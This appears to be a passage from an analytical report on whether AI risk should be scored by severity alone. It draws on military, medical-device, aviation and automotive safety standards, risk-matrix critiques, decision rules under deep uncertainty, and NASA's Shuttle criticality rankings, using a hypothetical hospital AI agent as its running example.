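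The department therefore requires assessors to consider potential severity together with how much control the software has over hardware. It defines five software control categories. Autonomous software controls potentially dangerous hardware, and no person or other system can detect a fault and step in before an accident. Semi-autonomous software also controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. Redundant fault-tolerant software issues commands that a person or another system must complete, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard. Influential software gives operators safety-related information, but no accident follows if they fail to act on it. Software in the last category has no effect on safety.

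Assessors combine these categories with four levels of severity to get a software criticality index. An outcome is "catastrophic" if it involves at least one death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. It is "critical" if it involves a permanent partial disability, at least three people in hospital or a loss of at least $1 million. The index moves towards 1, the most critical level, as the software gains control or the outcome gets worse.

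| Index | Software functions that receive it | Safety work required | Risk recorded if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous with a catastrophic or critical outcome; semi-autonomous with a catastrophic one | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous with a critical outcome; redundant with a catastrophic one | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing | Serious |
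| 3 | Autonomous or semi-autonomous with a marginal outcome; redundant with a critical one; influential with a catastrophic one | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | All other functions that affect safety | Safety-specific testing | Low |
| 5 | Functions with no effect on safety | None | None |

Suppose software alone decides when an uncrewed supply truck brakes near soldiers on foot, and nothing else could stop the truck in time. A failure could kill someone, so the outcome is catastrophic. Because the function is also autonomous, its index is 1, and the contractor must analyse the software from its requirements down to its code and then test it in depth. If the contractor skips the code analysis, the programme records a High risk, and its manager must decide whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk.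 Adding an independent sensor that can stop the truck in time would make the software semi-autonomous, but the index would remain 1 because someone could still die. The index would fall to 2 only if a soldier had to confirm each movement and several independent safeguards covered each way the truck could hit someone.

The assessor never asks whether the braking software fails once in a hundred hours or once in ten million. The department says the criticality matrix "is not an assessment of risk". In an optional appendix, it adds that an index of 1 means the software needs more analysis and testing, not that the design is unacceptable.

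The programme does consider likelihood when it assesses the truck as a whole. The team assigns each possible accident a probability level, preferably from representative data and otherwise from descriptions such as "remote". On the department's example scale, remote means between one in a thousand and one in a million for a stated exposure, such as the life of one truck. A catastrophic accident at that level is a Serious risk, and one with a probability below one in a million is still a Medium risk. To assess the software's contribution to the risk, the appendix suggests counting the barriers between a defect and a catastrophe. The risk is High if there is no independent interlock, Serious if one interlock or human action remains, Medium if two remain and Low if three do. Each barrier makes an accident less probable, so counting them is a rough way to judge likelihood without estimating a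 numerical probability.

In *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a Pentagon working group reviewing the standard had found 62 gaps in it and would recommend whether to revise it, cancel it or adopt a civilian standard instead.

### Medical devices and the assumption of certain failure

ISO 14971 covers risk management for medical devices as a whole and uses Guide 51's definition of risk, which includes probability. A related standard, IEC 62304, covers the development of their software. Under its 2006 edition, if a hazard could arise from software failing to behave as specified, manufacturers had to assume that the probability of that failure was 100 per cent. They then sorted the software into class A, B or C according to the worst injury it could cause, and the class determined how much development work they had to do and document.

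Many readers took this to mean that harm was certain too. Medical Device HQ's *An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications* calls the statement one of the most misunderstood in the field. Under ISO 14971, the probability of harm can be split into the probability that a hazardous situation arises (P1) and the probability that it leads to harm (P2). A software failure is only one of the events that may have to occur before a patient is in danger.

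Suppose a fault makes the hospital's agent order ten times the right dose. The overdose reaches the patient only if the pharmacist and then the nurse miss it. If pharmacists miss one such order in 20 and nurses one in 10, P1 is 1 in 200 for each faulty order, even though the software has certainly failed. If half of these overdoses cause serious injury, P2 is 0.5 and the probability of harm is 1 in 400. The calculation assumes, perhaps optimistically, that the pharmacist's check doesn't make nurses less careful.

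IEC's 2015 amendment, *Medical device software*, narrowed the assumption that software failure has a probability of 1. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, manufacturers must still assume this, but only when they determine the software's safety class. IEC states in the introduction that the amendment also brought risk into the classification. In the new decision tree, reproduced in LDRA's *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing*, software starts in class C, the strictest. The manufacturer asks whether a software failure could create a hazardous situation and, if so, whether the risk is still unacceptable after considering safeguards outside the software. If those safeguards make the risk acceptable, software that could otherwise kill someone can end up in class A. Under the earlier edition, only hardware safeguards could justify a lower class.

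The US FDA's nonbinding guidance *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) similarly notes, in a footnote on risk assessment, that the probability of a software failure is often difficult to estimate. An unrealistically low estimate could lead a manufacturer to choose the wrong safeguards. The agency therefore considers it prudent, in some cases, to focus on identifying failures that could create hazardous situations and to set their probability to 1.

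The FDA also uses a severity test to decide how much documentation to ask for. It recommends "enhanced" documentation, with a detailed design specification and more test reports, if a software failure could present a probable risk of death or serious injury. By "probable" it means only that the risk is not purely hypothetical. Manufacturers judge this before considering any safeguards. StarFish Medical, a device design firm, noted that the 2021 draft differed here from IEC 62304, which has manufacturers consider safeguards first, so the same software could face different requirements under the two texts. The FDA kept its approach in the final guidance.

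Neither choice removes likelihood from the rest of the file. The FDA recommends that manufacturers set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, estimate the risk of each hazardous situation and evaluate the risk that remains after safeguards. But when nobody can estimate the probability of harm, ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to list the possible consequences and use the list to evaluate and control the risk. For a failure such as an intruder using the agent's retained credentials, this is probably the most direct authority in any safety standard for working from severity alone.

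### Whether certain failure makes every severe hazard look alike

The Johner Institute objects to assuming that software is certain to fail, except in the classification step. It wants manufacturers to estimate the actual probability of software defects and derive the risk from that. If manufacturers assign every failure a probability of 1, a program with ten years of trouble-free use looks no safer than one finished last week. Two failures that could each kill a patient would receive the same rating, so the manufacturer would have no basis for choosing which to fix first.

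Hazards still differ in how likely the other events in the sequence are. The overdose in the example harms a patient in 1 of 400 cases. If the agent silently cancelled an order for an essential drug, and no later check would reveal this, the figure might be 1 in 2. Both calculations assume that the software has failed, but comparing them shows that the cancelled order is the failure that needs another safeguard.

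Setting the failure probability to 1 is also different from leaving probability out. It gives an upper bound on the chance of a loss, which can be enough to make a decision if the probability has a stated unit, such as per year. For instance, the second check on the agent's orders had a break-even probability of 0.4 per cent a year. Suppose the $50 million failure it prevents requires a software fault and the simultaneous breakdown of two other safeguards, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance each time the fault occurs. If the fault is certain to occur once a year, the chance of the loss is 0.1 per cent, and the hospital can decline the check without knowing how reliable the software is. But if the fault might occur ten times a year, the chance is about 1 per cent and the check is worth buying.

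The reply works only if there are barriers and someone can estimate how often they fail. An agent that writes directly to a trading system or a medication record may have no barrier between a fault and the harm. Severe hazards then do look alike, a problem NASA also had with its severity-ranked list of critical Space Shuttle parts. The assumption also gives developers no credit for making the software itself fail less often. Despite these drawbacks, the FDA's caution makes sense for devices that can kill, because overestimating the likelihood of failure wastes money on safeguards, whereas underestimating it may leave patients without them.

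### Aircraft and cars

Civil aviation regulators apply different standards to software and to the whole aircraft. For large aircraft, a catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. They derived that figure from past accident rates. Airliners had suffered roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, so they divided that rate by a hundred to set the limit for each one.

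Aircraft software has no target failure rate. Under DO-178C, the industry standard that regulators accept, developers assign software a level from A to E according to the worst failure condition it could contribute to. Level A, for catastrophic conditions, has 71 objectives for planning, development, review and testing. Level D has 26 and level E has none. Meeting the objectives does not establish a failure rate, and the committee behind the standard cautions engineers against treating a level as a failure rate.

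The one-in-a-billion calculation therefore mainly covers hardware that breaks at random. Regulators address programming mistakes through the prescribed work and backup systems, so an aircraft can meet its numerical target even though nobody has calculated the probability that its software will cause a crash. Aviation is a stronger precedent for not estimating the probability of software failure than for having no numerical safety target at all.

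A severity rating can also depend on an unstated judgement about likelihood. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had rated unintended activation of this software as "major", two steps below catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing based this rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. In effect, Boeing's engineers had judged that a crew was very unlikely to lose control, and recorded that judgement as a lower severity rating. Lowering an AI agent's rating because a human supervises the agent relies on the same kind of assumption.

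ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, is closer to the AI scores. Engineers rate a hazard by how severe the injuries would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where a fault would matter, and whether the driver could keep control. They do not include how often the component fails. Together, the ratings give a level from A to D that determines how rigorous development must be, and the stricter levels add numerical targets for random hardware faults. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using the car standard for military systems, on the grounds that the military standard does little to define which safeguards suit which level of risk.

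### The severity rule in human rights practice

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should address all the harm they cause or contribute to. A company that can't do everything at once should start with the impacts that are most severe or that delay would make irremediable. Severity depends on how grave the harm is (scale), how many people it affects (scope), and how far anyone could restore the victims to their earlier position (irremediability).

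In the hospital, a leak of psychiatric records would rank above a run of billing errors, even if the errors were a thousand times more likely. The leak does graver harm to each patient, and the hospital can't undo it as it can refund a bill. The reason for setting likelihood aside is partly moral, because the hospital saves money by skipping prevention while patients bear the harm, which makes a low probability a convenient excuse for the hospital not to act.

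This rule sets the order in which a company addresses harms it has already identified. Deciding which potential harms are plausible enough to list requires at least a rough judgement of likelihood. The rule also doesn't set how much to spend on the first harm before turning to the second. The UN human rights office's interpretive guide treats severity as the main factor in prioritising potential impacts but allows companies to consider probability too. The OECD's 2018 due diligence guidance for companies goes further and ranks impacts by both severity and likelihood. The rule gives a hospital good reason to investigate its worst potential failures first, but little help in judging whether a failure is now improbable enough to accept.

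### How well these precedents fit AI

The engineering standards all use severity to set the amount of work and account for likelihood separately, in the military matrix for the whole system, the numerical target for aircraft or a device maker's evaluation of residual risk. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) likewise describes a safety-engineering process in which engineers evaluate the likelihood and consequences of hazards before they specify safety requirements. An AI framework follows these precedents if its tiers determine which analyses and tests a developer must complete and a separate assessment covers how likely the remaining harms are. Many organisations that adopt an AI score will have no such assessment.

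The prescribed work is also harder with a trained model. People write the requirements, design and code for conventional software, so reviewers can trace a braking rule to the lines that carry it out. Training produces a model's behaviour from examples, so no line of code contains the rule for a safe dose, and often nobody has written down what the model should do in every case. The 2006 assumption in IEC 62304 concerned software that fails "to behave as specified", and it is unclear what that means for an agent whose only specification is to help doctors with their orders.

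Conventional specifications have gaps too. The 737 MAX software responded to a faulty sensor reading as its designers intended. Carmakers have a separate standard for such cases, ISO 21448. The National Academies describe it as covering systems that work as intended but encounter situations beyond their capabilities. These cases are likely to make up a larger share of the danger with trained models.

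The specification of an AI component can include probability. According to slides from NAVAIR (2021), the US Navy's aviation systems command, expectations for AI-developed code need to define a likelihood of success, unlike those for traditional code. A requirement might be to recognise a person on the road in 999 of 1,000 cases. This weakens the argument of section 4.4 where errors are common, because a developer can run a model on a million varied cases and count its mistakes, much as a manufacturer counts broken pumps. It still has force for rare failures, given the limits of testing.

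The Department of Defense nevertheless intends to extend its approach to AI. DeLuca and Vega's course outline in *Defense Acquisition University Courses on Artificial Intelligence and System Safety Engineering* (2024) includes a criticality index for AI functions and a set of level-of-rigour tasks for AI. Whether those tasks make failures rarer is an empirical question. For conventional software, the department describes hazard analysis and level-of-rigour tasks as essential to making accidents less likely, but it does not say how much less likely.

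A developer can avoid part of the difficulty by assuming the model will misbehave and rigorously checking a barrier around it instead. The hospital could install a short conventional program that rejects any order above a drug's maximum dose. Reviewers could analyse every line, and the protection would not depend on how often the model errs. This applies the medical-device approach to AI, and it suits harms a simple rule can recognise. It would do little against an agent that persuades a doctor of a wrong diagnosis with a plausible summary, because no short program can tell a sound summary from a misleading one.

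The severity scales also group together AI failures of very different sizes. The military standard's highest category begins at a single death, so a fatal dose for one patient and an attack that disables hundreds of hospitals would both be catastrophic and could both receive an index of 1. That makes sense if the index tells developers to do all the available safety work on both, but it doesn't help someone who can't do it all, or who must decide whether to deploy the agent once the work is finished.

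## What theory says about scores without probabilities

If an organisation can prevent only one of two failures in the same severity category, it can't use the category to choose between them. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, usually starts with expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

Suppose the hospital can fix only one of two failures this year. Failure A would cost $100 million and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening in a given year, so its expected loss is $100 a year. Failure B would cost $100,000 and has a 20 per cent chance, so its expected loss is $20,000 a year. A severity score ranks A first because A would cost a thousand times more, so the hospital would fix A even though B's expected loss is 200 times larger.

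Defenders of severity scores can object that nobody knows A's probability, but a bound on it can be enough to rank A and B without a point estimate. Suppose the security staff can say only that A's probability lies between one in a million and one in a hundred. A's expected loss is then between $100 and $1 million a year, a range that includes B's $20,000. The break-even probability, at which the two losses are equal, is 2 in 10,000, because $20,000 divided by $100 million is 0.0002. If the staff can show that A's probability is below 1 in 10,000, the hospital should fix B first.

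The break-even probability also depends on how much each fix reduces the chance of failure. If the two fixes cost the same, but A's only halves the chance of failure while B's eliminates it, A should come first only if its probability is above 4 in 10,000.

If the staff cannot narrow the range, they have to decide how to weight the probabilities within it. Using the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 1 in 10,000, gives A an expected loss of $10,000 and puts B first. If they instead treat every order of magnitude in the range as equally likely, A's average probability is about 11 in 10,000 and its expected loss is about $109,000, which puts A first. The highest probabilities in the range account for most of that average, so the hospital might do best to spend money first on finding out whether they are realistic.

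### Why likelihood bands do not cure the problem

An obvious remedy is to rate likelihood as well and rank risks with a risk matrix, as several standards recommend. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share, possibly under 10 per cent, of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can give very different risks the same rating, or even rate the smaller of two risks higher.

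A risk matrix might divide probability and severity into five equal bands from 0 to 1, with severity measured as a fraction of a $100 million loss, and score each failure by multiplying its two band numbers. A failure with a probability of 0.39 and a severity of 0.39 is in band 2 on both axes and scores 4. A failure with a probability of 0.01 and a severity of 0.99 is in bands 1 and 5 and scores 5. Yet the first failure has an expected loss of $15.2 million, about 15 times the second's $990,000.

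This matrix also ranks the hospital's two failures in the wrong order. At one in a million, A scores 1 × 5 = 5. B's loss is tiny on this scale, so B scores 2 at most. The hospital has considered likelihood and still puts A first, because one in a million and 19 per cent both fall in the lowest band.

Cox found that risk matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes his demonstration, which uses a two-by-two matrix and hazards whose frequency and severity always add up to the same total. Suppose that total is 0.75 and each axis is split into low and high at 0.5. A hazard with a frequency of 0.05 and a severity of 0.70 is rated medium because one value is high, but its risk, frequency times severity, is only 0.035. A hazard with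 a frequency of 0.35 and a severity of 0.40 is rated low, although its risk is 0.14. Every hazard rated medium in this example has a lower risk than every hazard rated low, so ranking them at random would be more accurate. AI agents probably have a similar pattern, with many small mistakes and few disasters.

The problem is partly geometric. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that points of equal risk lie on downward-sloping curves, but cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so no grid can follow the curves. Cox therefore looked for colourings that at least keep the extremes apart. Every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one, a slight increase should not turn green directly into red, and cells with equally extreme risks should share a colour. Only one three-colour scheme for a 3×3 or 4×4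 matrix meets these conditions. In that scheme, the left column and bottom row are entirely green, and red appears only towards the top right.

A matrix that meets Cox's conditions has to colour a catastrophe green if it falls in the bottom row, which contains the least likely events. That row's likelihood band starts at zero, so even its cell for catastrophes includes some negligible risks. The US military standard instead rates a catastrophic accident as a Medium risk even when its probability is below one in a million. That is defensible if the military considers a catastrophe worse than its expected loss suggests, but it means rejecting Cox's premise that risk is probability times severity.

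Logarithmic bands help. If each band covers a factor of ten and the score adds band numbers instead of multiplying them, B correctly ranks above A when A's probability is one in a million. But two risks with the same score can still differ almost a hundredfold. The lowest band may also be too wide. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports that the lowest likelihood band in the UK's National Risk Register covers everything below 1 in 500. The hospital's break-even probability of 1 in 5,000 falls inside that band, so the register's matrix could not show which failure to fix first.

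It is less clear how much damage these faults do in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix with logarithmic bands on Canadian data about 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions. The more severe infections were generally rarer, as in Cox's example. The matrix still put the larger risks in the higher category, but its low-risk category included risks that differed a thousandfold. It ranked risks in the wrong order only after the researchers added hypothetical data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices, but to inform decisions rather than drive them.

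Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel were more critical after reviewing 30 oil and gas papers that recommended matrices. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a petroleum magazine's summary of their work, reports that they found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. Most of the papers coloured their matrices inconsistently. One typical scale put every loss above $20 million in its top band, so a loss just over that amount would fall in the same band as BP's roughly $50 billion loss from the Macondo blowout. Small changes to the width of the bands could also greatly change the ranking.

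They also found that the ranking can depend on whether high or low numbers stand for greater danger. Suppose that, on five-point scales, a rare catastrophe has a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 5, and a moderate failure has a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 3. Multiplying gives 5 for the catastrophe and 6 for the moderate failure, so the moderate failure ranks first. If the same judgments are recorded on scales where 1 is the worst rating, the catastrophe scores 5 × 1 = 5 and the moderate failure 4 × 3 = 12. Low scores now mean greater danger, so the catastrophe ranks first. Five of the 30 papers used scales on which low numbers were worse.

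Some AI schemes don't use bands for likelihood. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, multiply likelihood by severity to score the ways a test of language models could mislead its users. They start every likelihood at 1.0 and reduce it for each precaution, so two precautions that each halve it leave 0.25. The reductions are expert judgements, and multiplying them together assumes each precaution works as well on the cases the other missed as on the rest. If both miss the same cases, the true likelihood is 0.5.

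Defenders say critics misunderstand what matrices are for. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, says matrices keep workshops on track and prompt discussion that can be more useful than the rating. In a reply to the critics, he adds that a matrix is rarely an organisation's only tool and can be cost-effective for simple or urgent risks. The UK Ministry of Defence says matrices are easy for non-specialists to understand. If a nurse, a security engineer and a pharmacist disagree about which cell a failure belongs in, they may discover that they have different accidents in mind, which is worth knowing even if they ignore the score.

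Defenders of risk matrices also commonly argue that numerical data are scarce. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble with Risk Matrices*, replies that the verbal judgements in a matrix have all the weaknesses of subjective estimates. A lack of data is therefore a reason to distrust the matrix as well as numerical estimates.

The evidence that matrices improve understanding is mixed. In two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants in total, Sutherland and colleagues found that matrices were not always better than a short text. Labels that grew geometrically, such as 1, 5, 25 and 125, helped people understand scales on which each step multiplies the risk. But the redesigned matrices did not change participants' preference for reducing the impact of a hazard over reducing its likelihood. If a hospital adopts a matrix to correct an overemphasis on severity, its staff may still focus on severity.

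### Choosing without probabilities

Decision theorists have also developed rules for people who cannot agree on any probabilities. Dominitz and Manski (2026) describe the usual approach in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*. The decision maker lists the available actions and the possible states of the world, and knows how each action would turn out in each state but not which state is true.

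Suppose the developer of the hospital's agent has finished a new version, which either is safe or has a hidden defect that would cause overdoses. The developer can release it to every customer, release it to ten closely monitored hospitals, or hold it back. The table gives the net benefit to the developer and patients, in millions of dollars. Regret is how far a result falls short of the best available result in the same state.

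| Option | If safe | If dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Limited release | 60 | −50 | 50 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 100 |

**Maximin** means choosing the option with the best worst case (*The Big Three*, 2020). The worst cases are −1,000, −50 and 0, so the developer holds the agent back. Under the same rule, it would give up a likely gain of $60 million to avoid a loss of $50 million, even if everyone thought the loss very unlikely. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a paper on models that combine climate and the economy, describes maximin decisions as often too conservative.

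Maximin's recommendation also depends on which worst cases are considered. If the developer holds back, hospitals could buy a rival's more dangerous agent, leading to a $1.2 billion loss. Including that case would give holding back the worst possible outcome, so maximin would favour the limited release. Severity scores have the same weakness when they rate the harm an agent could do but not the harm that could result from not using it.

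**Minimax regret** means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the limited release. This rule is less cautious than maximin because it counts missed benefits as well as losses. A common objection is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which option the rule selects. Suppose the developer could instead spend the year building overdose-detection software, which would earn $60 million if agents of this kind prove dangerous and lose $300 million otherwise. Its largest regret is $400 million, so the developer would reject it. But adding it raises the best result in the dangerous state from zero to $60 million, which raises the largest regret of the limited release to $110 million. The rule now selects holding back, whose largest regret is still $100 million.

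**Robust decision making** means testing each option in many plausible cases and looking for one that performs acceptably in all of them. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies this method to climate policy, using several competing models without giving each an explicit probability. The developer's analysts might combine three chances of danger (0.1, 1 and 10 per cent) with three possible losses from a full release ($200 million, $1 billion and $10 billion), and assume that a limited release would cause a twentieth of the loss. A full release then has an expected loss in three of the nine cases, reaching $910 million in the worst. The limited release has an expected gain in all nine, though only $4 million in the worst.

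The analysts still have to decide which cases to include, even though they do not have to say which is most likely. If they added a case with a 30 per cent chance of the $10 billion loss, the limited release would lose an average of $108 million in it. Leaving that case out amounts to judging it too unlikely to matter. The method is still useful because it shows what would have to be true for the preferred option to fail, and the developer can investigate that.

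The **precautionary principle** has several versions. Under a strict one, the developer holds the agent back until it has shown that the agent is safe. Under a milder one, lack of proof of harm is no excuse for omitting affordable safeguards. This version favours the limited release. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for dangers to which nobody can assign probabilities. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this principle would justify regulating AI to address an existential threat even without conclusive evidence.

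But precaution may itself depend on a probability. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) examines a version of the precautionary principle that calls for relatively low-cost measures to protect any AI system with a significant probability of being sentient. According to the paper, people who cannot tell whether a system meets that threshold cannot apply the principle with confidence. The same problem arises with the hospital's agent if "dangerous" means more than conceivably dangerous.

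### The probabilities that a choice implies

Arguably, every such choice implies a range of probabilities. With the payoffs in the table, a full release has the highest expected value if the chance that the agent is dangerous is below 4.0 per cent. The limited release is best between 4.0 and 54.5 per cent, and holding back is best above that. A developer that holds back therefore acts as if the agent is more likely than not to be dangerous, even if it used maximin and never mentioned a probability.

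The argument's formal basis is a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. He showed that people whose choices meet certain consistency conditions choose as if they had assigned probabilities to the possible states and were maximising expected utility, where utility measures how much they value each outcome. Similar reasoning applies to a severity score with a cut-off. If the hospital buys the $200,000 second check for every agent that scores above 9.0, it acts as if each had at least a 0.4 per cent yearly chance of the $50 million failure.

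The implied range depends on the developer's values as well as its beliefs. If the developer considers a dollar of harm from overdoses as bad as ten dollars of lost benefit, holding back becomes the best option at a probability of 10.7 per cent instead of 54.5 per cent. So nobody can infer the developer's beliefs from its decision alone.

People who see AI catastrophes as deeply uncertain can reply that Savage's conditions are too strict. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which implies that they give black a chance below one third. Many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which implies that they give black a chance above one third. No single probability for black fits both choices. Savage's followers consider this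 a mistake, while others see a reasonable preference for known odds.

The list of states may also be incomplete. Dominitz and Manski think decision theory has to cover people who cannot form credible probabilities, and people who suspect that something not on their list could happen. They propose giving each state a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs among the possibilities. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to one. For a state nobody has described, Dominitz and Manski would set limits on how good or bad the results could be, instead of assigning probabilities to them.

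In practice, these weights can act much like probabilities. If the developer gives the safe state full membership and multiplies each regret in the dangerous state by that state's degree of membership, it should switch from the limited release to the full one when the weight falls below 0.04. If it maximised expected value instead, it would switch when the probability of the dangerous state fell below 4.0 per cent. Dominitz and Manski insist that the two concepts differ, but the developer still has to decide how seriously to take the danger, and its choice of release depends on the weight it sets.

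Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainties, in which neither the probability nor the impact of bad outcomes can be calculated. If so, an assessor has no better basis for rating the severity of a failure from 1 to 10 than for rating its likelihood.

The reply from deep uncertainty does show that an implied probability is not evidence about the world. The 54.5 per cent comes from the payoffs, so it gives no information about the agent's defects. It is still useful as a check on the developer's reasoning. If nobody there would defend a figure that high, the developer needs another reason to hold back, such as a duty to patients or a special aversion to large losses, and can then ask whether it applies that reason consistently.

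### Heavy tails and irreversible losses

Expected loss also has weaknesses, which help explain the appeal of severity scores. A distribution of losses is heavy-tailed if extremely large losses, though rare, are likely enough to have a big effect on the expected loss. A standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α, where *m* is the smallest possible loss and a lower α means a heavier tail. If α is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite.

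Suppose an agent's incidents cost at least $10,000 each and α is 1.1. The average cost is $110,000, but half of the incidents cost less than $19,000. Only about 1 in 158 costs more than $1 million, yet these account for 63 per cent of the expected loss. The first 100 incidents have a 53 per cent chance of including none of them, and the recorded average would then probably be around $41,000. A hospital that relied on those records would greatly underestimate the expected loss, even if it had counted every incident correctly.

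Nobody has established that AI losses follow such a distribution. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, finds that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses appear to be rising. It warns that losses could become heavy-tailed if little effort goes into controlling extreme risks. Insurers would then need much more capital for the same expected loss, and if the tails were heavy enough, selling more policies would no longer spread the risk. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) gives a simple mathematical model in which losses stay at zero until a system crosses a critical threshold and can then become arbitrarily large. The model shows how a heavy tail could arise, but it doesn't establish that real systems have such a threshold.

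*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that researchers should try to bound the probability and size of the worst outcomes instead of reporting average performance. It adds that AI systems face adversaries, who look for the conditions that make a system fail.

Adversaries also make it risky to multiply separate averages. Suppose the agent gets 1 per cent of orders wrong and doctors miss 10 per cent of wrong orders when tested. Multiplying gives 0.1 per cent. But if an attacker chooses the busiest nights, when doctors miss 60 per cent, the figure for those nights is at least 0.6 per cent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which the true expected loss is 2.1 times the product of the separate averages. In that case, adversaries trigger 3 per cent of all episodes but 98 per cent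 of the worst 1 per cent, and the loss that only one episode in a thousand exceeds is 210 times the expected loss.

The same paper compares this with banking. A bank budgets for expected losses and holds capital to cover much larger ones. The paper says that for AI agents, safeguards that contain the damage must replace capital, and that prevention is the only protection against irreversible harm. Averaging also offsets bad years with good ones, but a hospital that has closed cannot benefit from later good years. A hospital that accepts a 1 per cent chance of ruin every year has about a 39 per cent chance of ruin within 50 years, even if the risk looks worthwhile on average each year.

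Irreversibility also makes waiting more valuable. Suppose the developer puts the chance of danger at 3 per cent. A full release now has an expected value of $67 million, compared with about $57 million for the limited release. Suppose also that six months of tests would reveal any defect, but the delay would reduce the benefit of a safe release from $100 million to $90 million. Testing first is worth about $87 million, because the developer can cancel the release if the tests find a defect. Testing first is better than an immediate full release whenever the chance of danger is above about 1 per cent. The developer would overlook this option if it compared only releasing now with never releasing.

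One response is to report extreme losses separately. Srivastava's *R-BED* framework (2026), which he says has not yet been validated, separates expected loss, tail loss and "stressed" loss, and does not combine them into a single score. Stressed loss is the loss in a specified severe scenario, so it needs no probability. A severity rating could serve as a rough measure of stressed loss, as long as it isn't mistaken for expected or tail loss.

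Another option is to limit the probability of a ruinous loss directly. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, recommends replacing matrices with ranges of values, simulations and a loss exceedance curve, which plots the probability of losing more than each amount. The hospital could require that the chance of losing more than $50 million stay below 1 in 10,000 a year, and use expected loss to choose among the options that meet this limit. The hospital needs only an upper bound on that probability to apply the rule, but when the bound is this low, an error in the analysis may be more likely than the loss.

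## How estimates of rare accidents have fared

In the 1970s, American engineers took two nearly opposite approaches to rare disasters. NASA ranked the parts of its Space Shuttle by the worst that could happen if they failed. A government-funded team instead calculated how often the core of a nuclear reactor would melt. Shuttles and reactors have both had disasters since, so both approaches can now be compared with what happened.

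### NASA's list of critical parts

NASA moved away from numerical risk estimates early in the Apollo programme. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) link the change to early estimates that gave missions a very small chance of success. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), an outside audit of NASA's safety work, suggests the reason was that the agency lacked a large statistical database. Both accounts may be right, since engineers with few data often assume the worst. Apollo crews landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts, so the early estimates were probably too pessimistic.

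For the Shuttle, NASA relied on failure modes and effects analysis. Contractors listed the ways each piece of flight hardware could fail and the worst effect of each failure. A part was "Criticality 1" if its failure could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle, and "1R" if that could happen only once its backups also failed. NASA prohibited flying with such parts unless managers granted a waiver, so engineers wrote a rationale for keeping each one.

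By January 1986, 2,369 items came under these two labels, and NASA's instructions were to treat them all alike. Managers told the National Research Council's committee that this was right because all the failures were equally catastrophic. But 56 Criticality 1 failures had occurred in flight on the orbiter, the part of the Shuttle that carried the crew, without causing the worst-case effect. The committee called it "illogical to dissociate the probability of an event or its consequences from decisions" about risk.

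That month, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its solid-fuel boosters. NASA had given the joint its highest rank, Criticality 1, in 1982, so new evidence that gas was eroding the O-rings could not raise it. Some data suggested that cold made the erosion worse, but the people responsible apparently considered the data inconclusive, and the rationale for keeping the joint did not mention it.

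The ranking was only part of the problem. According to the National Research Council, the erosion data were not visible enough, or soon enough, to affect the launch review. A ranking by probability would also have failed without those data. But anyone who had to justify a probability for the joint would have had a reason to look for them.

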